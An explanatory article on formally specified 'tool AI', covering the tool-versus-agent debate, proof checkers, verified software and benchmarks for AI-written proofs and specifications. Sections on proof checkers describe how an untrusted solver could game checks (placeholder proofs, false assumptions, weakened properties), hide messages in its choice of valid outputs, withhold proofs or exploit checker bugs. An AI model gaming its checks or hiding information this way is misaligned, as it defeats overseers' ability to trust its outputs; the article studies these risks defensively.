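# Formally specified tool AI: how it is meant to be safe and what may limit its usefulness

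## What formally specified tools are and why they were proposed

A formally specified tool is an AI system that receives a task written in a mathematical language and returns an answer, a design or a program that people can check against the task. A mathematician might give such a system a conjecture and get back a proof. An engineer might give it the required behaviour of a control program and get back code, with evidence that it behaves as required on every possible input. People decide whether and how to use the results, and the system does not act on them itself. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep very capable AI systems from causing harm, took an interest in such tools because people would not need to trust the system's motives if they could check its output.

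The proposal combines an argument from 2011 and 2012, about whether an advanced AI needs to act in the world at all, with the much older practice of proving properties of computer hardware and software. The two were brought together in 2019 because of a worry about AI systems that model people.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which explained why he would not recommend donations to that organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected a future AI, far more intelligent than any person, to reshape the world to maximise a utility function (a numerical score of how good an outcome is). The institute therefore wanted to find a function that would lead to good outcomes for people when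 maximised. Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and ask again. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably follow from it and which other actions score well, whereas the agent executes A. He argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought that most or all modern software already allowed this.

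A later post, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the distinction with a deliberately crude example. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, a person reads both plans before either is carried out.

Karnofsky's claim about safety was fairly narrow. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. What he denied was any reason to expect deliberate trickery, since neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to bring something about in the world. Nor did he think a powerful tool harmless. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, he agreed that it would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever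 that user wanted. (The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea of a "tool mode" to Karnofsky's discussion of this exchange the same year.)

The emails also contain a sketch of the tool in code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky described the part that handles the request as "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants", so his first version of tool AI included a model of a person.

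Tallinn worried more about the part that predicts outcomes. He suspected that the proposed system was either a narrow AI or a general question-answering system. A narrow AI would be safe only because it fell well short of human ability at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. A general system would seem safe only because both men were picturing it working on a narrow problem. He also pointed out that the separation would be easy to undo, because a simple master program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next step, and takes it, is an agent.

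A formal specification replaces the model of the user in this design. People write the parameter P themselves, in mathematics, so the program no longer has to work out what they meant. Some tasks don't need the predictor either. Whether a proof establishes a theorem depends only on the proof and the theorem, so the program doesn't have to forecast how the world will react. Designing a bridge or a drug still requires prediction, because the statement to be proved concerns physical effects.

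### Formal specifications and proofs

A formal specification is a precise, mathematical statement of what a system must do; that is close to the wording of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Take a program f that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. In words, the result must be at least as large as a, at least as large as b, and equal to one of them. In symbols:

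∀a ∀b: f(a, b) ≥ a ∧ f(a, b) ≥ b ∧ (f(a, b) = a ∨ f(a, b) = b)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The last part is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can hold would meet the specification.

One way to gain confidence in the program is to test it on some pairs of numbers and check the results, but testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. If the computer stores each number in 64 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all.

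A proof covers every pair of numbers. Suppose the program returns a when a ≥ b, and returns b otherwise. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. Otherwise, b is larger and the result is b, so the same conditions hold. These are the only two cases, so the statement is true even of pairs that nobody will ever try. Proofs about useful software work the same way but involve far more cases than a person could work through, so engineers leave much of the work to other programs.

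The general procedure described by Seshia and colleagues takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. The verifier then outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it doesn't. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. With some verifiers, a "yes" comes with a proof, or certificate, that others can check. In a formally specified tool, the AI is the solver, which does the searching and delivers an output with a certificate. A small separate program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the certificate.

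Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, uses deadlock to show what a proof gives users. Programs that do several things at once use locks to stop their parts from interfering with one another, and such a program can deadlock, or freeze, when two parts each wait for the other to release a lock. A proof that a program is deadlock-free assures every user that this will never happen, whereas a month of trouble-free running would not. For programs that react to their surroundings, Wing includes the environment in the claim, writing E, M ⊨ P to mean that program M, in environment E, satisfies property P. The assurance does not cover properties that nobody wrote down or surroundings that differ from the description of E.

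Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" more loosely, to include best-effort simulations that search for violations of a formal statement. Manufacturers use these simulations, which can find errors but cannot show that none remain. The case for formally specified tools depends on the strict sense, in which a proof covers every case that the specification covers.

Not every requirement can be formally specified, and the same paper gives an example from self-driving cars. It is straightforward to state formally that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every other object. But a specification for the component that tells humans from other objects would have to define what counts as a human in a camera image. The paper acknowledges that such specifications are hard to write, and perhaps impossible where the task involves some version of the Turing test (in which a machine has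 to pass for a person in conversation). It recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, which helps whenever people can write down a property of the whole system.

Karnofsky had little faith in proofs of safety, so the later combination of tools with formal specifications is slightly odd. His 2012 essay quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and only afterwards discover a mistake in the proof, or in the formal definition of "safety" it relied on. Dai noted that this happens a lot in cryptography. Even if a hundred of the world's most able and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that an AI's utility function was good for humanity, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome from switching the AI on above 90 percent. He offered tools as an alternative to relying on such an argument.

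The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky objected to relying on a proof to justify letting an all-powerful agent remake the world with no chance of correction. A proof that a piece of code has some stated property is much narrower in scope, and people can still examine, test and discard the code. But Dai's point about wrong definitions also applies to these narrower proofs.

### Human models and the dispute of 2019

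By the late 2010s, most safety research was instead trying to have AI systems learn human values, which are hard to write down, from what people say they prefer, how they behave, or which outputs they approve of. In February 2019, Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, questioned this approach in their post *Thoughts on Human Models*. According to MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), they proposed that the field begin prioritising "approaches that work well in the absence of human models".

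Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean any model that an AI system builds from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and any model of the processes that produce those expressions. The term also covers attempts to model or imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour, even when nobody is trying to capture preferences. This definition is broad enough that a system can contain a human model that no one meant to put there. For example, a language model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about what people believe, want and do.

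Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating those preferences. A person's actual preferences are what that person would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins available to researchers, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and time. Human models are also stand-ins. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a model can predict perfectly and still be wrong about what is good for those people, and a system that has it can produce work that looks good without being good. This was the first of several reasons they gave for caution.

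They then listed five kinds of existing work that do not rely on human models, including methods for interrupting an AI safely, methods for confining it, and "AI systems with clear formal specifications (e.g., some versions of tool AIs)". The post does not discuss such systems by name again, but it describes a difficulty they face. Someone has to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on a model of people, and humans must do this either alone or with help from systems that do not model humans. The post also raises the question of how people would use an AI that could prove any theorem to bring about a better future.

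Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He thought the approaches on the list seemed to do without human models only because their proponents argued that they were safe and didn't address whether they were useful. To be useful, he argued, they would have to model humans. He added in parentheses that tool AI with formal specifications might be the one exception, but he expected such systems to have "an upper limit on usefulness", because an AI needs a lot of information about what people want in order to do it. The disagreement over formally specified tools began with these brief remarks and half a line in the list, and neither side described a particular tool or estimated where the limit would lie.

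That exchange mixes three claims: people can verify what a formally specified tool returns, the tool can work without a model of humans, and its usefulness is limited because it lacks one. They need to be considered separately because evidence for one does little to support or refute the others.

Whether a system's output can be verified is a separate question from whether the system models humans. If a language model trained on human writing produces a proof and a reliable checker accepts it, the theorem is as secure as if the proof had come from a system that had never processed text about people. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself has no model of human wishes, yet it offers no guarantee that its moves are good. The phrase "without a human model" may describe the specification, which can avoid any reference to people, or the solver, which could have learned a great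 deal about people and still work on that specification. Most of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries concern what the system itself has learned, so a specification that doesn't mention people would not be enough to answer them.

The claim about usefulness could fail even if the other two hold. People who write a specification know what they want, and the specification gives the machine some of that knowledge. If they can write specifications for enough valuable tasks, the limit on usefulness may be too high to matter much. Shah may also have been right that there is a limit but wrong about its cause. Proofs might take too much work, or nobody might be able to describe the physical world accurately enough to prove anything important about it. Then the tools would be less useful than hoped, and giving them a model of human wishes would do little to help.

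## How a proof checker lets people use a solver they do not trust

Suppose someone asks an AI solver for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The solver returns 83 and 97. The user can confirm with one multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8051, so they don't need to know how the solver found the numbers or why it returned them. If it had returned 81 and 99, the user would have multiplied them, gotten 8019, and rejected the answer.

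Finding the factors takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the primes in order has to rule out 22 before reaching 83, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical amount of time. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty.

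### From a specification to an accepted output

A formally specified tool applies the same procedure to harder tasks. The two factors needed no certificate because anyone could check them directly. When the output alone doesn't show that it is correct, the solver must also supply a certificate. People can use the outputs the checker accepts, and discard those it rejects or send them back to the solver with an error message.

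Programs need a certificate because tests cannot cover every input. In Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs, a specification can be a theorem about a program that nobody has written yet. The solver has to supply both the program and the proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules.

The earlier function f returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. The kernel would check the two-case proof one step at a time and accept it. If the solver instead submitted a program that always returns a, its proof would need a step showing that a ≥ b even when b is larger. The rules allow no such step, so the kernel would reject any proof the solver offered.

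The kernel can be small because it doesn't need to find proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to LCF, a system built at Stanford and later developed at Edinburgh.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain why finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, for example. A checker reads only the string it is given. They mention a 300-line checker for Metamath, a simple language for proofs, that takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Doubling the length doubles the checking time but squares the number of candidates. Checking is fast only if there is a proof of manageable length, and some true statements may not have one.

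The checker takes only the specification, the output and the certificate, so the solver's motives do not affect its verdict. To deceive users about a theorem, a solver would have to get a false proof past the kernel. It could still withhold a proof it had found, or claim that a problem has no solution, which needs its own proof. The prover in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) looks for a proof of either the statement or its negation. If it finds neither, its users learn nothing about whether the statement is true.

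The solver must also be unable to change what it has to prove. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a language model might get around a check. It could leave the placeholder "sorry" where Lean expects a proof, add a false assumption from which anything follows, or replace the required property with a trivially true one. To prevent this, Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so that the solver can write only the proof. A separate program then confirms that the proof contains no placeholders and uses only permitted axioms (statements assumed without proof). Anyone with the same files can repeat the check.

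### Proof-carrying code and the case for provable safety

George Necula, a computer scientist, applied this idea to software from untrusted sources in 1997. In his scheme, called proof-carrying code, the recipient of a program first sets a safety policy, for example that the program must never read memory outside its own area. The program's author attaches a proof that it complies, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If someone alters it on the way, the computer runs it only if the proof still shows that it complies.

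Necula's method was first used for fairly simple properties, partly because people had to be able to produce the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that machine learning can now find proofs too complex for people to create. They propose requiring such proofs before powerful software can run. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI systems would write the code and the proofs. Computer chips would run only code that came with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this code to be ordinary software, because the inner workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and find the proofs.

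"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that requiring AI systems to provably meet human specifications is the only way to guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its central point about proofs is hard to dispute, since no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. But it also assumes that people can describe physical and social systems precisely enough to prove that an action is safe. Checking a proof takes little computation, but that does not make those descriptions easier to write.

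### What an accepted proof leaves open

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the request for factors of 8051 had left out "greater than 1", the solver could have returned 1 and 8051. The specification of f fixes the correct result for every pair of numbers but doesn't limit the program's running time, so a program that took a year to compare two numbers would still meet the specification.

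A solver can also choose among all the outputs that meet the specification. Suppose a user asks for two 300-digit primes to make an encryption key. The checker will accept any two such primes that come with proofs that they are prime, but the solver then has the key and may have shared it. The solver could also hide a message in its choice. A choice among k outputs can carry log₂ k bits, and there are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes of 300 digits, so a single prime can carry nearly a thousand bits.

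This matters more for an untrusted solver than for a human engineer. An engineer who works from a loose specification will usually fill the gaps with something sensible, whereas a hostile solver could look for the most harmful output that still passes. People can reduce the solver's freedom by adding requirements, but they remove it completely only if the specification has a single solution. The request for factors of 8051 has a single solution if it also says which factor comes first. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed a way to prevent a hostile solver from influencing which valid solution people receive, but he later added a note saying that it doesn't work. If people only want to know whether a theorem is true, they can keep the checker's verdict and delete the proof unread.

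The checker may also contain errors. Experts can read a small kernel in full, and they can run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. These precautions matter more here than in ordinary mathematics, because a mathematician is unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug that lets a false proof through, but a capable solver searching for anything the kernel will accept might well find it. Even a perfect kernel runs on a chip, and usually on an operating system, that could have faults.

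### Verified software and its cost in labour

Engineers had proved important properties of real software long before AI systems could help much. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. The original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

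HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later tested whether verified software could withstand attack. Engineers rebuilt parts of the software in several vehicles, including an unmanned helicopter that used seL4 to keep its programs separate. Professional hackers started with control of a non-critical part of the helicopter's computer and tried to reach the flight controls from there, but failed. David Dalrymple directs a programme on mathematical assurance for AI at ARIA, a UK research funding agency. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he cites HACMS as proof that formally verified software "can be made meaningfully secure".

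The failed attack is a different kind of evidence from the proof, because the hackers could try only some attacks but were free to look for weaknesses that the specification had missed. The helicopter also shows that engineers don't always have to verify all the software, since seL4 confined the unverified software to its own part of the computer.

Formal verification has required a great deal of expert work. The seL4 proof took about twenty person-years, including time spent building tools that later projects could use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and that large ones often take years. As a result, engineers have mostly reserved formal verification for a few critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

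### AI systems that write code and proofs

AI could remove much of this labour. Bursuc and colleagues measured AI's progress as of 2025 with a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The researchers tested nine models, generally giving each five attempts per task and showing it the checker's error messages after each failure.

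| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The researchers discarded some specifications before testing. The Lean percentages also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. At least one model solved 41.8 percent of those tasks.

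The differences between languages partly reflect how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny, the model adds hints to its program and an automatic solver fills in the routine steps. Verus works similarly for programs written in Rust, but the proofs have to deal with details such as numbers too large for the space the computer gives them. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that another reason the models did worse in Lean is that most of the Lean they saw in training was mathematics.

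These were small tasks, typically solvable in under 100 lines. The researchers examined a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language.

They also tried giving the models a description of each task in ordinary language, using one set of 157 tasks. It didn't significantly improve the results. That is modest evidence that a solver can work from a formal specification without being told what people wanted it for, at least on short, textbook-like problems. (The models had all learned from human writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a solver without that background would do as well.)

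Results improved sharply in 2026, although the new figures come from different sets of tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of the 423 Lean tasks that Yao selected from the benchmark, working on each in a loop of up to 50 calls with a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library. When Yao repeated the 2025 procedure without extended reasoning, newer models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors, which suggests that much of the gain came from the longer loop and the search tool.

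Models score lower on harder tests. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests them on 77 classical algorithms, with matching specifications in all three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.86 percent in Dafny but only 11.69 percent in each of the other two. The models did fairly well on sorting and basic data structures but struggled with graph algorithms.

Proving an existing program correct is usually easier than writing both the program and its proof. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) completed the proofs for 92.7 percent of 782 existing Dafny programs. The prover that Ganguly and colleagues built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements from an industrial collection. They also made a harder set of statements about Rust programs that an AI had written and translated into Lean. The prover proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 of these, with half an hour for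 each.

There is less evidence about large systems. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents helped port CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. That is fast compared with seL4, but the agents had an existing compiler and proof to follow. Verifying a new system of that size would also require working out a specification and how to prove that the system meets it.

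In mathematics, AI systems have moved from competition problems to open research questions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

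About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors and promised quick corrections, the first of which came the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

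When a result has no Lean proof, specialists have to check the whole argument, which can take months or years for a major problem. When the kernel has accepted a proof, they can concentrate on whether the formal statement, including its definitions, expresses the original problem. That is usually a much smaller job, but someone still has to do it. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems OpenAI claimed to have solved.

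## Why a proved result can still be the wrong result

Users of verified software have to check the specification against what its writers wanted, much as mathematicians check formal statements against the original problems. A proof checker cannot make this comparison. The difference between what the specification says and what its writers wanted is called the specification gap.

Even in software and mathematics, people regularly write specifications that a wrong result can meet. The gap should be smallest in these fields, because programs and theorems are already formal objects, while a bridge or a patient must first be described in symbols.

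Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output y must be in order, with each item at least as large as the one before it:

∀i: yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The kernel would accept a proof of this, because an empty list has no neighbouring items that could be out of order.

The usual repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is still too weak if "the same items" means only that every value in one list appears in the other. Given 3, 1, 3, the program could return 1, 3 and drop the repeated number, which would matter if the numbers were payments. The specification must require each value to occur equally often in both lists. Every list of numbers then has exactly one acceptable output.

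As with the earlier function f, though, the specification doesn't limit the running time, and it doesn't limit memory either. A program could try every possible arrangement of the list until it reached one that was in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer that tried a billion every second could take 77 years. If the items are records, the order of equal items can matter too. Someone who sorts a list of bookings by surname may expect each customer's bookings to stay in date order, but a proof that the program meets the repaired specification doesn't guarantee that they will.

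A specification can also be too strict. If a sorting specification required each number to be larger than the one before, no output would be acceptable for a list with a repeated number. This kind of mistake usually wastes time without reducing safety, because the solver fails and people look for the reason. An over-strict assumption is more dangerous, because if a theorem covers only inputs that meet some condition, and no input does, the theorem is true of every program.

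Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies a similar distinction to AI agents, in which verification checks whether an agent's actions always obey the stated rules and validation checks whether the consequences are acceptable. He also points out that there are infinitely many acceptable courses of behaviour, so nobody can list them, and a rule that covers them all may be impossible for a program to check. Rules that a program can check may forbid some behaviour that people would have wanted.

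### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs from a search of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that must keep their data consistent, even if messages are lost or a machine crashes.

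Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, treated each read from the network as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another bug let a client insert extra commands by putting line breaks in its request. A third could destroy data because the server erased its old saved copy before safely writing the new one. The proofs were valid, but they relied on false assumptions about the surrounding code. In Wing's notation, E, M ⊨ P, the description of the environment E was wrong.

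One of these eleven bugs crashed code generated from the verified program itself. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to build a list of the missing entries and ran out of memory. Neither the proof nor the sorting specification covers memory use.

Only two bugs were in specifications, and the more instructive one was in IronFleet. A client that receives no reply usually sends its request again, so the server has to recognise duplicates, or it might add the same payment to an account twice. IronFleet's server did recognise them, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they meant to prove did not include handling duplicates, and they added a comment to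 the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect duplicates to be handled.

The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar, where a check tested the wrong variable and could never fail. The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such errors. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. The bugs they did find were concentrated in components that typically contained only a few hundred lines of code. Components that small are practical to test, and the researchers'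 own toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) had found a similar pattern in compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. The researchers generated random C programs and translated each one with several compilers. If the resulting programs behaved differently, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, but the cases in which it silently produced wrong code came from parts that its developers had not verified. Its verified optimising stages had none of the errors that appeared in those stages of every other compiler. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong code from the version of CompCert then under development.

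One of CompCert's specifications, its formal description of the PowerPC processor, left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor does not have. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such an instruction, and it did.

People get less protection when they verify a design and then write the code by hand. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, from Antithesis, which sells software testing, discusses bugs in unverified implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi's server also uses. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers must make their own assumptions about what it leaves out. A formally specified tool avoids part of this problem if its certificate covers the finished code.

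### Theorems that were easier than intended

A theorem doesn't depend on a network or a disk, so if the checker is correct, only the statement can be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a project led by Google DeepMind that translates mathematical problems into Lean. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. It covers many of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. AI provers regularly work through the collection, so there is now a good record of what happens when a capable solver is given a flawed statement.

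The best-known case is Erdős problem 124. At the end of November 2025, Lean users learned that Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, had solved it. The problem starts from a set of number bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum with at most one term for each base, where each term uses only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. For example, 25 = 9 + 16, because 9 is written 100 in base 3 and 16 is written 100 in base 4. (The bases have to be large enough in number, or small enough in size, that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they add up to exactly 1.)

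The question has two versions. One allows the last digit of a term to be 1, while the other requires a chosen number of final digits to be 0, which leaves fewer usable terms. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists both in Lean and marks the first as solved. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom explained that the first version was the easier one and that its proof was on the level of a competition problem. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, which Erdős and three co-authors had posed in 1996.

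The proof answers the easier question as Erdős asked it in two collections of problems from 1997, so this was not a translation error. The Lean statement did contain an extra condition by mistake, but the proof didn't use it. Bloom suggested that Erdős, who died in 1996, might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said more definitely that Erdős had omitted a key condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

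Other cases were clearer. A month earlier, mathematicians working on Erdős problem 707 had found an existing translation of it into Lean, but the translation was wrong "for a subtle reason", according to a passage from their paper in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). *Formal Conjectures* traces the fault in problem 728 to a mathematical error in the original text. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a formal proof that *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes as fully resolving the problem.

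None of this requires a deceptive solver. A prover searches for any proof that the kernel will accept. If a mistake has made a hard problem easy, the proof that exploits the mistake may be the only one the prover can find.

*Formal Conjectures* calls a statement that fails to capture the intended mathematics a misformalisation. Contributors had fixed 291 of them:

| Where the mistake arose | Kind of mistake | Number fixed |
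|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresenting the text, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| Translation into Lean | Misunderstanding how Lean defines an object or operation | 103 |
| Translation into Lean | Misreading Lean's syntax, for example by misplacing brackets | 9 |
| Text that leaves something out | Relying on conventions that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Text that is itself wrong | Misreporting an earlier publication | 15 |
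| Text that is itself wrong | Mathematical error | 1 |

About 87 percent of the mistakes arose in translating texts that were accurate and explicit. However, this figure includes only mistakes that someone noticed, and a wrong bracket is easier to notice than a convention that every expert in the field assumes.

Many of the mistakes with Lean's definitions involve cases that a mathematician would never think about. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Another mistake was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The polynomial 3x + 5 should qualify, but Lean also gives it a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial could meet the definition, and any statement about all such polynomials would have been true because there weren't any.

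A small difference in wording can have the same effect. Problem 918 asks about an infinite graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. In the original source, every subgraph of a certain size must need at most a countably infinite number of colours to give joined points different colours. A later source dropped "at most", so every such subgraph had to need exactly that many. If a subgraph may leave out lines between its points, it can have no lines and need only one colour, so the answer was trivially no. The translators then restricted the question to subgraphs that keep all the lines between their points, but AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, found a trivial solution to that version as well.

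To estimate how many mistakes remained, DeepMind's researchers audited a fixed set of 100 statements that did not include open problems. At least 14 were unfaithful to their source. Seven of these differed slightly but were no easier than the originals, and four were impossible to prove as stated. Only three were weaker than intended, so proving them could give false assurance. That rate is fairly low, but mathematicians experienced in Lean review every contribution to the project, and few users of a formally specified tool would have reviewers that skilled.

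### Specifications written by AI

If AI systems can write programs and proofs, they might also write the specifications. A user would describe the task in ordinary language and the AI would translate the description into a formal statement, a process called autoformalisation. Researchers measure how well this works by comparing the AI's specification with a reference specification written by a person.

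Write Q(x, y) for the reference, meaning that y is an acceptable output for input x, and Q′(x, y) for the AI's version. Two conditions have to hold:

Soundness: ∀x ∀y: Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y)

Completeness: ∀x ∀y: Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y)

A specification is sound if it accepts no wrong outputs and complete if it accepts every right one. "The output is in order" is complete for sorting but not sound, because it accepts an empty list even when the input isn't empty.

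Testers can use examples to look for violations. For the input [3, 1, 3], the specification is incomplete if it rejects [1, 3, 3], and unsound if it accepts [], [1, 3] or [3, 1, 3]. Passing such tests doesn't establish that the specification is sound or complete for every input. That requires a proof that the two specifications are equivalent.

Two benchmarks from 2025 illustrate these methods. For *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues wrote 189 programming tasks, each with a description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. They scored the models' specifications mainly by testing them. In the paper's first version, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote specifications that counted as sound and complete for 51.0 percent of the tasks, correct code for 61.4 percent and proofs for only 3.6 percent, with one attempt at each.

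The other benchmark, *CLEVER*, by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, has 161 tasks and a stricter standard. The model has to write a specification without seeing the reference specification and then prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it is correct. The best method completed all of these steps for one task. A model can fail this benchmark even if it wrote a good specification, because it may be unable to prove the equivalence.

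The 2026 results for Lean and Dafny show that the figures for proofs are now far out of date. Specifications have also improved, although the evidence is less systematic. A contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) recalled that Formal Conjectures used to receive many translations from people who had used AI "blindly". The contributor said that AI systems had since become much better, and that some people now passed reviewers' comments to an AI and returned with a satisfactory correction. According to *Formal Conjectures*, most of the recent submissions involve AI tools.

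Better models will make fewer mistakes, but nobody can prove that an AI's specification matches what the user wanted. A proof relates formal statements to one another, and an intention isn't a formal statement. If the user wrote the intention down formally and proved the AI's specification equivalent to it, the user's version might also fail to match the intention. VERINA and CLEVER avoid the problem by treating a person's specification as correct. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a user who already had such a specification would not need an AI to write one.

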